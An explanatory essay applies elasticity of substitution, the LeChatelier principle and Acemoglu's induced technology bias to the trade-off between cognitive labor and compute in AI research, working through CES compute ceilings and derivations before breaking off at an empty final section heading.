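# Equilibrium factor bias and why long-run elasticities of substitution exceed short-run ones, with the case of labor and compute in AI research

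## Two inputs, two time horizons, and the question for AI research

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. It tends to be higher in the long run than in the short run. When one input becomes plentiful, people change their technology and working methods to use it, so a shortage of the other input limits them less than it did at first. Economists call inputs factors, and they use the term equilibrium factor bias for the way technology shifts toward one factor as supplies change. Much of the theory comes from Daron Acemoglu's *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (2007), which gives conditions under which a larger supply of an input shifts technology toward it.

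Economists developed these ideas to study workers and machines, or skilled and unskilled workers. Forecasters of AI have since applied them to AI research, whose two main inputs are thinking and computing power. AI systems already do a good part of the thinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Thinking may become very cheap while the number of chips grows slowly or not at all. Whether AI research could then keep speeding up depends partly on how well thinking can replace computing power, and on how much that improves once research methods adapt.

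### AI research as a production function

A production function gives the output that each combination of inputs yields. For AI research, it can be written as Y = F(L, K), where L is cognitive labor, K is research compute, and Y is the speed at which AI software improves. Cognitive labor is the thinking work done by people or AI systems, and research compute is the computing power that runs AI experiments. Software here means everything except the hardware, including model architectures, training methods and data. The marginal product of either input is the extra speed gained from one more unit of it while the other input stays the same.

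A chip that trains a test model adds to K, but a chip that runs a copy of an AI researcher adds to L. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the first use experimental compute and the second inference compute. The distinction is easy to overlook because a lab can move the same chip from one use to the other.

Different mixes of labor and compute can produce the same rate of research progress. A lab short of compute can have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) suggest that labor might replace compute mainly through careful design and selection of experiments. They also present the sceptics' opposing view that ideas must eventually be tested in experiments that use a lot of compute, however clever the people or machines that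 had them.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, puts a number on this trade. John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933 introduced it independently. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that goes with a one percent change in their relative marginal product:

σ = (% change in L/K) ÷ (% change in MP_K/MP_L)

If cognitive labor grows by 10% relative to compute, and an extra unit of compute becomes 20% more valuable relative to an extra unit of labor, then σ is 0.5. Compute gains value quickly because labor is a poor replacement for it. When σ is 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so additional labor without additional compute adds nothing. When σ is infinite, one input replaces the other at a constant rate, whatever their proportions.

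Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when σ is above one. Suppose labor increases tenfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, the marginal product of labor falls a hundredfold relative to that of compute, so the total value of labor, measured at its marginal product, falls to a tenth of its previous level relative to that of compute. At σ = 2, the relative marginal product falls only about threefold, so labor's total contribution grows relative to compute's. With two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), more labor raises the marginal product of compute at any finite σ, even when the two are gross substitutes, though the effect is smaller when σ is higher.

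### The CES function and the compute ceiling

Nothing forces σ to be the same number at every mix of inputs, but the arithmetic is far easier if it is. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced a production function with this property, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between zero and one and sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity σ, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are gross complements when ρ is negative and gross substitutes when it is positive. At ρ = 0 the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^α L^(1−α), and σ equals one. Some textbooks flip the sign of ρ; HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, for example, uses σ = 1/(1 + ρ).

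Now keep K fixed and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by a growing number, so it shrinks toward zero and the labor term drops out of the bracket. What remains is

Y → α^(1/ρ) K

which is a finite number. This is the compute ceiling, the highest speed of research that a lab could reach with its present compute and unlimited cognitive labor. If ρ is zero or positive, output grows without bound as labor does, and no ceiling exists.

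Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the formula to AI research with equal weights, α = 0.5. When L, K and today's speed all equal one, the ceiling is 2 to the power 1/|ρ|. The table shows this ceiling for several values of ρ, along with the speeds that the same function yields for finite increases in labor, all as multiples of today's speed.

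| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Compute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

Small differences in σ change the ceiling greatly. Raising σ from 0.71 to 0.83 lifts it from 5.7 to 32, and at σ = 1 there is no ceiling. But the curves are almost the same near the starting point. If labor doubles, speed rises by 38% at ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) and by 41% at ρ = 0 (σ = 1). This makes the ceiling hard to estimate from data. As Forethought points out, the data behind estimates of ρ often cover labor-to-capital ratios that vary by only about a factor of two, while the scenarios of interest involve increases of many orders of magnitude. Holding σ constant over that whole range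 is an assumption made for convenience.

The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute, which discussions tend to leave out. At ρ = −0.4, a weight of 0.3 gives a ceiling of about 20, and a weight of 0.7 gives about 2.4. In principle, one could infer the weight from a lab's accounts, since a firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues list these spending shares among the biggest unknowns that better data from AI companies could resolve.

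The ceiling limits the speed of progress, so a lab at its ceiling still improves its software, at up to 5.7 times today's pace in the ρ = −0.4 case. If new ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, that pace will then fall.

### What the two horizons hold fixed

We have said little about technology so far. Suppose a lab suddenly has ten times its usual supply of cognitive labor. At first it still uses experimental procedures designed for when researchers' time was scarce, and the additional researchers mostly wait for chips. Later it may redesign the procedures to include more analysis before each run, smaller test models, and closer monitoring so that failing runs stop early. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is different before and after the redesign.

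The short-run elasticity of substitution holds technology fixed, while the long-run elasticity lets technology adjust fully to the new input ratio. Acemoglu (2016), in the lecture slides *Directed Technological Change*, writes the relative price of two kinds of labor as a function D of their relative supply and of technology. With technology fixed, D always falls as the relative supply of an input rises. To get the long-run curve, he lets technology depend on relative supply and substitutes that relationship into D. The short-run and long-run elasticities come from the slopes of these two curves, and a flatter curve means a higher elasticity σ.

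If labor rises by 10% relative to compute and its relative marginal product falls by 20% while the lab's methods stay the same, the short-run σ is 0.5. If the relative marginal product then recovers to 8% below its starting level once the lab has changed its methods, the long-run σ is 1.25. In this example, labor and compute are gross complements in the short run and gross substitutes in the long run. The size of the recovery depends on which technologies are available. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, build a model of capital and labor in which the shape of the technology frontier, the set of available techniques, determines the long-run elasticity, while the cost of switching techniques keeps the inputs complementary in the short run.

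In this definition, compute stays fixed on both horizons and only technology changes, whereas in many textbooks the long run is the period in which a firm can build more factories. The long run is reached when technology has finished adjusting, however long that takes. Rebuilding an industry's methods around a new mix of inputs may take decades, but Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. One objection to this conjecture is that new research methods need testing, which uses compute.

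### Augmenting an input and favoring it

Describing which way technology adjusts requires distinguishing factor-augmenting from factor-biased technology, which are easy to confuse. A factor-augmenting technology acts as if it multiplied the quantity of one input. For example, a method that gets the same information from half the computing power is compute-augmenting, because it lets a lab's existing chips do the work of twice as many. A factor-biased technology raises the marginal product of one input, either relative to that of the other (relative bias) or outright (absolute bias). When σ is below one, the relative bias of a compute-augmenting method is toward labor.

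Put multipliers A_L and A_K on the two inputs in the CES function, so that A_L·L replaces L and A_K·K replaces K. The ratio of marginal products is then

MP_L/MP_K = [(1 − α)/α] × (A_L/A_K)^((σ−1)/σ) × (L/K)^(−1/σ)

The effect of a rise in A_K depends on the sign of the exponent (σ − 1)/σ, which equals ρ. If σ is above one, the exponent is positive and a rise in A_K lowers labor's marginal product relative to compute's. If σ is below one, the exponent is negative and a rise in A_K raises it. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so a method that doubles the effective quantity of compute also doubles the marginal product of labor relative to that of compute. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and the method favors neither input.

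If researchers in a lab have a long backlog of ideas waiting for chips, halving the compute that each experiment needs clears the backlog, and good ideas become the scarce input. So when labor and compute are gross complements, technology that makes compute go further favors cognitive labor, the abundant input.

With the multipliers, the ceiling becomes α^(1/ρ)·A_K·K, so doubling A_K doubles the ceiling. Raising A_L, for instance by making each AI researcher think faster, brings the lab closer to the ceiling without raising it.

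### Why the long-run value matters

A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone, on a constant amount of hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do all of AI research improve AI software, and the improved systems then do the research better. Forethought is worried about this partly because most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, by tracking chips or setting thresholds of computing power, and such rules would be much less effective if software could improve rapidly without new chips.

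Whitfill and Wu show where σ enters. In their model the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes whether past improvements make further ones easier or harder to find, and λ, at most one, allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows along with A. If σ is below one, the compute ceiling bounds F however large L becomes. Growth can then explode only if φ exceeds one, and in that case a constant team of human researchers could have set off an explosion unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above one, the condition loosens to φ + λ > 1, which they think possible. Their own two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of one.

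This condition should use the long-run σ, provided that research methods adapt while the loop is still running. A short-run σ below one would mean a slow start, but we could infer little from it about where the process ends.

Knowing the right σ would not be enough to tell whether an intelligence explosion will occur. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post, points out that a CES function describes a single period, whereas an explosion depends on how ideas accumulate from one period to the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds an explosion in 49% of simulated draws from a model with no experiment bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the current feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger.

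Algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones, which suggests that progress would be slower on fixed hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, developers might, in the long run, look for algorithms that make ever better use of small runs.

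## The LeChatelier principle: why more room to adjust means a larger response

If compute stopped growing, and developers gradually turned to algorithms suited to small runs, their response to the shortage would be larger after a few years than in the first month. This is an example of a general result in economics, that someone who is maximizing something reacts more strongly to a price change when more of their choices are free to vary. Paul Samuelson brought the result into economics in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) and named it after the French chemist Henry Le Chatelier, who had proposed a rule for physical systems in the 1880s.

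In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) explained the physics with a balloon. Squeezing a balloon compresses the air inside and warms it. The balloon shrinks more if the heat can escape into the room than if insulation traps it. Similarly, when the wage rises, a firm that hires labor and rents land cuts back on labor, and it cuts back more if it can also change how much land it rents. Both results follow from the mathematics of a maximum. Samuelson did not rest the economic result on the analogy with physics, and he was scornful of economists who look for entropy or energy in markets.

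The response is short-run when land is fixed and long-run when land can vary. Acemoglu swaps the two terms in one sentence of the 2005 working paper version of his article on equilibrium bias, where he writes that employment of a factor that has become more expensive falls "more in the short-run than in the long-run". The preceding sentence uses the terms correctly.

### Deriving the long-run response

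Suppose a lab buys x units of cognitive labor at a price of p each. Let θ be one other thing the lab can change, such as the amount of analysis its procedures require before each experiment. (This θ is unrelated to the constant in Whitfill and Wu's growth equation.) The function f(x, θ) is the value of the lab's research after it has paid for everything except labor. The lab wants to maximize

f(x, θ) − px

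Subscripts stand for derivatives, so f_x is the marginal value of labor, f_xx is the rate at which that value changes as labor grows, and f_xθ is the rate at which it changes as θ grows.

In the short run θ is fixed. The lab buys labor until another unit is worth exactly what it costs, so f_x = p. If the price then changes by a small amount dp, labor has to change by an amount dx that satisfies f_xx dx = dp. The short-run response is therefore

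dx/dp = 1/f_xx

which is negative, because each extra unit of labor is worth less than the one before.

In the long run the lab also sets θ at its best level, where f_θ = 0. To stay at the best level after a change in labor, it must change θ by dθ = −(f_xθ/f_θθ) dx. The condition for labor is now f_xx dx + f_xθ dθ = dp. Substituting for dθ gives

dx/dp = (1/f_xx) ÷ (1 − q), where q = f_xθ²/(f_xx f_θθ)

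The long-run response is thus the short-run response divided by 1 − q. q cannot be negative, because its numerator is a square and its denominator is the product of two negative numbers. At a proper maximum q is also below one, since otherwise the lab could gain by changing x and θ together. Dividing by 1 − q therefore makes the response larger, unless θ makes no difference to the value of extra labor, in which case q is zero and the two responses are equal.

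Intuitively, q is the size of each round of adjustment relative to the one before. When the price of labor falls, the lab buys more of it. The extra labor changes the best level of θ, and the new θ leads the lab to buy still more labor, by q times the first increase. The next round adds q² times the first increase, and so on. The total increase is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) times the first.

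### A worked example, with either sign

One example is f(x, θ) = 10x − x² + xθ − θ²/2. Here f_xx is −2, f_θθ is −1 and f_xθ is 1, so q is one half and the long-run response should be twice the short-run one. At a price of 4, the lab buys 6 units of labor and sets θ at 6. If the price falls to 2 while θ is fixed at 6, the lab buys 7 units. Once it can revise its procedures, it raises θ to 7, which makes labor more valuable, so it buys 7.5 units. Each further step is half the size of the last, and x and θ both converge to 8. Labor therefore rises by 1 in the short run and by 2 in the long run. At the starting point, the short-run elasticity is one third, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the quantity of labor by a third of a percent, and the long-run elasticity is two thirds.

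In this example labor and θ are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. (Gross complements must meet a stricter condition, which also requires σ to be below one.) Suppose instead that θ is the number of ready-made software tools the lab rents, which do some of the same work as its labor. The function f(x, θ) = 22x − x² − xθ + 12θ − θ²/2 describes such a lab. Its second derivatives are the same as before except that f_xθ is −1.

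| | Price 4 | Price 2, θ fixed | Price 2, θ free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor and θ are complements | x = 6, θ = 6 | x = 7, θ = 6 | x = 8, θ = 8 |
| Labor and θ are substitutes | x = 6, θ = 6 | x = 7, θ = 6 | x = 8, θ = 4 |

The lab with tools buys exactly as much labor as the lab with procedures. More labor makes the tools less useful, so the lab gives some up, and having fewer tools leaves more for labor to do. The cross term f_xθ is squared in the formula because it acts once when labor changes θ and again when θ changes labor, so a negative sign cancels. Samuelson thought this was the remarkable part of the result. He gave pumps and insecticides as an example of complements, and organic and inorganic fertilizers as an example of substitutes.

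### Why large changes can break the principle

The derivation uses the values of the derivatives at the starting point, which barely move when the price change is small. When the change is large, f_xθ may change sign, so that labor and θ are substitutes when labor affects θ but have become complements by the time θ affects labor. The two effects then have opposite signs, and the adjustment in θ works against labor's initial response instead of adding to it. Samuelson noted in 1965 that one can build a counterexample wherever the sign changes.

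*Lecture 6*, from a University of Wisconsin economics course, contains a simple counterexample. A firm can make goods worth 10 with either two units of labor and no capital, or one unit of each. It can also shut down. Capital costs 3 per unit. At a wage of 2, the firm does best with two units of labor, for a profit of 6. Then the wage rises to 6. Two units of labor would now cost 12, so the firm shuts down until it can acquire capital. Later it acquires one unit, reopens with one unit of labor, and makes a profit of 1. Employment falls from 2 to 0 in the short run and then recovers to 1, so the long-run response is smaller than the short-run one.

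Working out the same firm's choices at other wages shows where the principle stops holding.

| Wage | Labor, capital fixed at zero | Labor, capital free | Profit, capital fixed | Profit, capital free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the wage rises only to 4, the firm follows Samuelson's principle. Capital replaces one of the two units of labor, so employment falls more in the long run than in the short run. At a wage of 6, the firm without capital employs no labor, so there is none for capital to replace. Adding a unit of capital makes hiring worthwhile, so capital is now a complement to labor rather than a substitute.

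The profit columns give another way to see this. Because the firm can change its capital in the long run, long-run profit is at least as high as short-run profit. The two are equal at the starting wage. When the wage rises slightly, profit falls in proportion to the amount of labor the firm employs. So if the gap between the two profits grows as the wage rises, long-run profit is falling more slowly, which means the firm employs less labor in the long run. The gap must grow at first because it starts at zero and cannot be negative, but it need not keep growing. In the example, it peaks at a wage of 5 and then shrinks, and the principle fails between wages of 5 and 7.

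This limitation matters a good deal for AI research, because cognitive labor might grow by a factor of a thousand or more, and a result about small changes need not hold for one that large.

### Conditions that cover large changes

Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended the result to price changes of any size. They require supermodularity, which means that raising one choice never reduces the gain from raising another. For the lab, more analysis in its procedures must never make extra labor less valuable, whatever amounts of analysis and labor it starts with. If the function is smooth, f_xθ must be zero or positive everywhere, whereas Samuelson needed only its value at one point.

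When the lab has only two choices, labor and θ, the argument needs no calculus. Suppose the price of labor falls. In the short run, θ is fixed at its old level, and the lab buys at least as much labor as before. In the long run, θ can adjust, and both labor and θ end up at least as high as they started, because cheaper labor favors more labor, more labor favors a higher θ, and a higher θ favors more labor. The price is the same in both cases, and the only difference is that θ is at least as high in the long run. Since a higher θ never lowers the value of extra labor, the lab buys at least as much labor in the long run as in the short run.

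If labor and θ are substitutes everywhere, the same argument works with the sign changed. We can treat the lab as choosing −θ, and more labor then always favors a higher −θ. The argument does not cover the shutdown example, because labor and capital there are neither complements everywhere nor substitutes everywhere. A unit of capital adds nothing to output when the firm has no labor, 10 when it has one unit, and nothing when it has two, so the value of capital rises and then falls as labor increases.

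The change of sign helps less when there are more than two choices. Suppose labor, capital and electricity are all substitutes for one another. A firm that cuts its labor will want more capital and more electricity, but having more electricity makes it want less capital. As *Lecture 6* points out, no set of sign changes makes this problem supermodular. Samuelson's result for small changes still holds for such a firm, but Milgrom and Roberts's theorem does not apply. An AI lab chooses its staff, data, software tools and experimental procedures together, and some of these are probably substitutes, so we should not assume the theorem covers it.

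Suen, Tseng and Silberberg (2000), in *The LeChatelier principle*, used ordinary calculus to show that the principle holds under a weaker condition than supermodularity. The condition is that the input whose price changes and the input that is fixed in the short run do not switch between being substitutes and complements over the range of the price change. Checking this still requires knowing how the inputs interact at amounts the firm may never have used.

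*Lecture 6* considers a single firm, but the principle may hold more reliably for a large group of firms. *The Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996) proves that it holds on average for large changes under weak conditions, so total supply may satisfy it even though no individual supply function always does. Price uncertainty can also complicate the principle. *LeChatelier Effects for the Competitive Firm under Price Uncertainty* (Snow, 2000) studies an owner-run firm that does not know what price its output will fetch. Whether its demand for labor responds more in the long run depends on the owner's attitude to risk as well as on how easily capital replaces labor.

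### Adjustment costs and the path over time

In all of these versions, some choices are completely fixed in the short run and the others can change freely. Real adjustment is rarely like that. A lab can rewrite its experimental procedures in a week by pulling people off other work, and hiring takes effort too. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025), in *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle*, replaced the all-or-nothing assumption with a cost of adjustment, which may apply to every choice at once. Milgrom and Roberts's version is the special case in which the cost of changing each choice is either zero or infinite.

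Dekel and colleagues keep essentially the same assumption about the payoff (a somewhat weaker form of supermodularity) and assume little about adjustment costs. They require only that reducing one part of an adjustment, while leaving the other parts alone, never raises the total cost. Fixed costs, costs that rise with the square of the adjustment, and hard limits on how far a choice can move all satisfy this condition. The short-run choice then lies between the old choice and the long-run one, apart from ties between equally good options. This holds whether or not labor is cheaper to adjust than capital, although textbooks usually assume that it is.

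Because of the condition on costs, the theorem does not apply when part of an adjustment costs more than the whole. For example, a lab's new scheduling system might work only with a new data format, so that changing one without the other costs more than changing both. Dekel and colleagues also give an example with a single choice. The best value moves from 0 to 2, but increases of less than 3 are impossible, while increases of 3 or more are free. The agent jumps to 3, because that is closer to 2 than 0 is, and returns to 2 when the restriction is removed. A lab that can buy equipment only in very large lots could overshoot similarly.

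Dekel and colleagues then follow the adjustment period by period. Their decision-maker looks ahead and weighs the gains from each change against its present and future costs. Under the same assumptions as before, there is a best path that always stays between the old choice and the new long-run one. This holds even if the costs vary from period to period, or if conditions fluctuate, as long as they stay between the old state and the new one.

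Guaranteeing that the response only grows over time requires further assumptions. The change in conditions must be one-time and permanent, the cost function must stay the same over time, the cost of adjusting several things must be the sum of the separate costs, and the payoff must be supermodular in the full sense. When only one thing adjusts, the last two requirements hold automatically. Decision-makers who care only about the current period move in the same direction as those who plan ahead, but they may move more slowly because they ignore that whatever they put off today will remain to be done tomorrow. To prove that they never move faster, Dekel and colleagues must also assume that each further unit of adjustment costs at least as much as the one before.

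The LeChatelier principle does not determine how fast adjustment happens, which depends on the size and shape of the adjustment costs. Forethought's conjecture that AI researchers could reorganise their methods in days or weeks is a claim about those costs, so the principle is no evidence for or against it.

### From a firm's demand to the elasticity of substitution

The principle concerns a firm's own-price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount of an input that the firm buys when that input's price changes by 1% and other prices stay the same. This differs from σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, because it includes changes in the firm's scale as well as substitution between inputs. When labor becomes cheaper, a firm uses more labor relative to compute, and it may also expand its whole operation.

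A firm's elasticity of demand for labor can be very different from σ. If a firm has constant returns to scale, a σ of 0.5, a fixed price for its output, and a fixed amount of compute, its own-price elasticity of demand for labor equals σ divided by the share of output that goes to compute. A 1% wage cut leads it to hire 1% more labor if that share is one half, and 2% more if it is one quarter. If the firm can instead rent as much compute as it likes at the going rate, and was breaking even before, a wage cut makes every unit of output profitable, and it will want to expand without limit. Its long-run demand for labor is therefore infinitely elastic, even though σ is still 0.5. So evidence that firms' demand for labor is more elastic in the long run is not, by itself, evidence that σ rises.

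In the economy as a whole, or in AI research on a fixed stock of chips, the amounts of the inputs are given and their marginal products adjust. The lab example also works in this direction, with θ now standing for technology. Suppose labor increases from 6 units to 8. With θ stuck at 6, the value of one more unit of labor drops from 4 to 0. If θ rises to its new best level of 8, the value drops only to 2. The same feedback that makes a firm's demand more elastic reduces the fall in labor's marginal product when labor becomes abundant. Acemoglu describes his results about technology as equilibrium versions of the LeChatelier principle, with changes in a factor's supply replacing changes in its price.

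But the principle covers only labor's own marginal product, while σ depends on labor's marginal product relative to that of compute. The economist Jonas Loebbing has since proved a version for relative demand, under further assumptions. Without such assumptions, the long-run σ could be lower than the short-run σ. Take again the lab with a short-run σ of 0.5, where 10% more labor relative to compute lowers labor's relative marginal product by 20%. Suppose new technology then raises the marginal product of labor by 5% and that of compute by 10%. The new technology has raised labor's marginal product, but labor's relative marginal product is now about 24% below where it started, so the long-run σ is about 0.4.

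## Weak equilibrium bias: technology follows the abundant input

For the long-run σ to be lower than the short-run σ, new technology would have to favor the scarce input over the abundant one. Many economists have read a well-known passage by John Hicks as predicting such a bias. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks asked why so many inventions save labor. He answered that a change in input prices is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions it prompts are directed to "economising the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Capital had grown faster than labor in Europe for several centuries, so labor had become relatively expensive and inventors had looked for ways to use less of it.

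Hicks called these inventions "induced" and those unrelated to prices "autonomous." He saw no reason autonomous inventions should save labor more often than capital, so he attributed the predominance of labor-saving inventions to the induced ones.

In an AI lab with plenty of cognitive labor, compute is the expensive input, so by Hicks's argument the lab's inventions should economize on compute. But if labor and compute are gross complements, inventions that make compute more productive raise labor's marginal product relative to compute's.

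### Salter's objection

Some economists doubted that prices steer invention at all. Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969) quotes W. E. G. Salter's 1960 reply to Hicks. Salter pointed out that an entrepreneur wants to reduce total costs, so even if wages rise, a new method that saves capital is just as welcome as one that saves the same amount of money on labor. William Fellner and Paul Samuelson argued similarly that a competitive firm hires each input until the last unit is worth what it costs, so in that sense no input is more expensive than another.

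Salter was right that entrepreneurs want to cut total costs, but the saving from using less of an input depends on how much the firm spends on it. Suppose labor makes up 80% of a firm's costs and compute 20%. A method that does the same work with 1% less labor cuts total costs by 0.8%, while one that uses 1% less compute cuts them by only 0.2%. If the two methods are equally hard to invent, an entrepreneur who cares only about total costs will choose the first.

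Economists built this idea into models in the 1960s. Charles Kennedy introduced the innovation possibilities frontier in 1964, as Acemoglu (2014) describes in *Localized and Biased Technologies*. On this frontier, faster improvement in the technology for one input means slower improvement in the technology for the other. Firms in Kennedy's model choose the point that reduces their costs fastest, so when an input's share of costs rises, they direct more innovation to that input.

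Nobody could explain why a firm would maximize the current rate of cost reduction when it should maximize its profits over time. But if a firm chooses both its inputs and the multipliers A_L and A_K on those inputs, doubling all four quadruples its output. A firm that takes prices as given may then have no profit-maximizing size. The models that Acemoglu and others developed from 1998 onward avoid this problem by having firms hire the inputs while separate inventors, who hold monopolies on their inventions, choose the technology.

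### What the theorem assumes

The first theorem in Acemoglu's 2007 article generalizes these models. There are two inputs, here cognitive labor L and research compute K, and their supplies are given. The only technologies are the two multipliers, so output is G(A_L·L, A_K·K). Technology costs C(A_L, A_K), in units of output. Whoever develops the technology chooses A_L and A_K to maximize

G(A_L·L, A_K·K) − C(A_L, A_K)

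Acemoglu shows that several market structures lead to this same problem. A public research body might choose the technology that maximizes output minus the technology's cost. A monopolist might instead sell machines that embody the technology. Its profit-maximizing price is a constant markup over cost, and its sales are proportional to G, so it also wants G to be large. The result extends to several monopolists who each supply a different technology. The theorem's algebra also applies to a lab that develops its own methods with fixed labor and compute, because the lab would face the same maximization problem.

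The production function G and the cost function C must both be smooth and homothetic, with G concave and C strictly convex. Homotheticity means that the relative marginal product of the inputs depends on their ratio and not on the scale of the operation, and that the relative cost of improving the two multipliers depends only on A_L/A_K. The CES function meets the conditions on G, but so do many functions whose σ varies with the mix of inputs.

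When A_L/A_K rises by 1%, a further improvement in A_L becomes δ% more expensive relative to a further improvement in A_K, where δ is the cost curvature. In Acemoglu's main example, the costs are η_L·A_L^(1+δ) and η_K·A_K^(1+δ), where η_L and η_K are constants. If δ is 1, each cost rises with the square of the multiplier. If δ is close to zero, the relative cost of improving one technology further hardly rises even when the developer pushes it far ahead of the other. Strictly convex costs rule out a negative δ, though other models of innovation allow one.

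### Deriving the response of technology

Let ℓ, a and w be small percentage changes in L/K, A_L/A_K and MP_L/MP_K. Two equations connect them.

The first comes from production. It is the earlier CES formula for the ratio of marginal products, written in percentage changes, and it holds for any production function that meets the theorem's conditions:

w = −ℓ/σ + [(σ − 1)/σ]·a

The second comes from the developer's choice. Raising A_L by 1% adds as much to output as hiring 1% more labor, so the gain is 1% of L·MP_L, the total value of labor. The cost is 1% of A_L·C_L, where C_L is the marginal cost of A_L. At the best technology the gain equals the cost. The same is true for compute, and dividing one condition by the other gives

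(L/K) × (MP_L/MP_K) = (A_L/A_K) × (C_L/C_K)

The left side is the total value of labor relative to that of compute, which is the same comparison of spending that answered Salter. The right side rises by (1 + δ)% whenever A_L/A_K rises by 1%. In percentage changes, then,

ℓ + w = (1 + δ)·a

Substituting the first equation into the second leaves

[(σ − 1)/σ]·ℓ = [(1 + σδ)/σ]·a

and therefore

a = [(σ − 1)/(1 + σδ)]·ℓ

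When labor becomes more abundant, technology shifts toward augmenting labor if σ is above one and toward augmenting compute if σ is below one.

When labor is abundant, any method that augments labor has more users, which economists call the market-size effect. Abundance also lowers the value of each unit of labor, which they call the price effect. The market-size effect is the larger of the two when σ is above one and the smaller when σ is below one.

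### Why the bias is never negative

The technology response determines which input the new methods augment. To find which input they favor, multiply the response by (σ − 1)/σ, the effect of A_L/A_K on labor's relative marginal product. The induced bias toward labor, for each 1% rise in L/K, is

(σ − 1)² / [σ(1 + σδ)]

The numerator is a square and the denominator is positive, so the bias can't be negative. The factor σ − 1 appears twice because σ determines both which input the developer augments and whether augmenting that input raises or lowers labor's relative marginal product. If σ is below one, both effects are negative, so their product is positive. The cross term f_xθ in the LeChatelier principle is also squared, so its sign doesn't matter either.

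Take δ = 1 and let labor rise by 10% relative to compute. With σ = 0.5, labor's relative marginal product falls by 20% while technology is fixed. A_L/A_K then falls by about 3.3%, as the developer concentrates on making compute go further. This raises labor's relative marginal product by about 3.3%, so it ends up about 16.7% below its starting level. (These figures use the formulas for small changes.)

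With σ = 2, labor's relative marginal product falls by only 5% at first. The developer now concentrates on augmenting labor, and A_L/A_K rises by 3.3%. This raises labor's relative marginal product by about 1.7%, so the total fall is 3.3%. A_L/A_K moves in opposite directions in the two cases, but both changes raise labor's relative marginal product.

This is the relative form of weak equilibrium bias, in which an increase in one input induces technology that raises its marginal product relative to the other input's. The bias is weak because labor's relative marginal product may still fall overall, as it does in both examples. Once σ exceeds 2 + δ, the induced bias more than offsets the initial fall, and the demand curve slopes upward.

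### What Hicks got right

In the 2005 working paper, Acemoglu uses these results to judge Hicks's passage. If labor becomes abundant and σ is below one, so that labor and compute are gross complements, developers augment compute, the expensive input, as Hicks claimed. If σ is above one, they augment labor instead, and his claim fails. Acemoglu says the claim is never correct about bias, because technology always becomes biased toward the input that has become abundant. He adds that applied economists sometimes confuse augmentation with bias by treating A_L/A_K itself as the measure of bias.

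Rosenberg has an example that fits the case of gross complements. In the early 1890s, bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool, which worked faster than the drills they used on the inside. The forming tool couldn't save much time while the hubs still had to wait for drilling. The makers then adopted an oil-tube drill, which used oil to cool and lubricate its cutting edge and clear away chips. This brought the two operations closer to the same speed. Speeding up the slower operation also made the faster tool more useful. In a lab with more ideas than it can test, experiments are the slower operation, as drilling was for the bicycle makers.

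Rosenberg gave the example as an alternative to explanations based on prices. He argued that firms can't look for improvements everywhere, so they work on the constraint that limits them most. For strong complements, this implies the same direction of technical change as Acemoglu's theorem, since the input that limits production also has the high relative marginal product. His explanation doesn't require the firm to compare the returns from every possible line of research.

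But Acemoglu's criticism applies better to later economists' reading of Hicks than to what Hicks wrote. Hicks defined a labor-saving invention as one that raises the marginal product of capital more than that of labor. By that definition, his claim that growing capital induces labor-saving inventions means that technology becomes biased toward capital, the abundant input, which agrees with the theorem. The disagreement arises because "saving" can also be taken to mean augmentation, though Hicks defined it only by marginal products.

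### From the bias to a long-run elasticity

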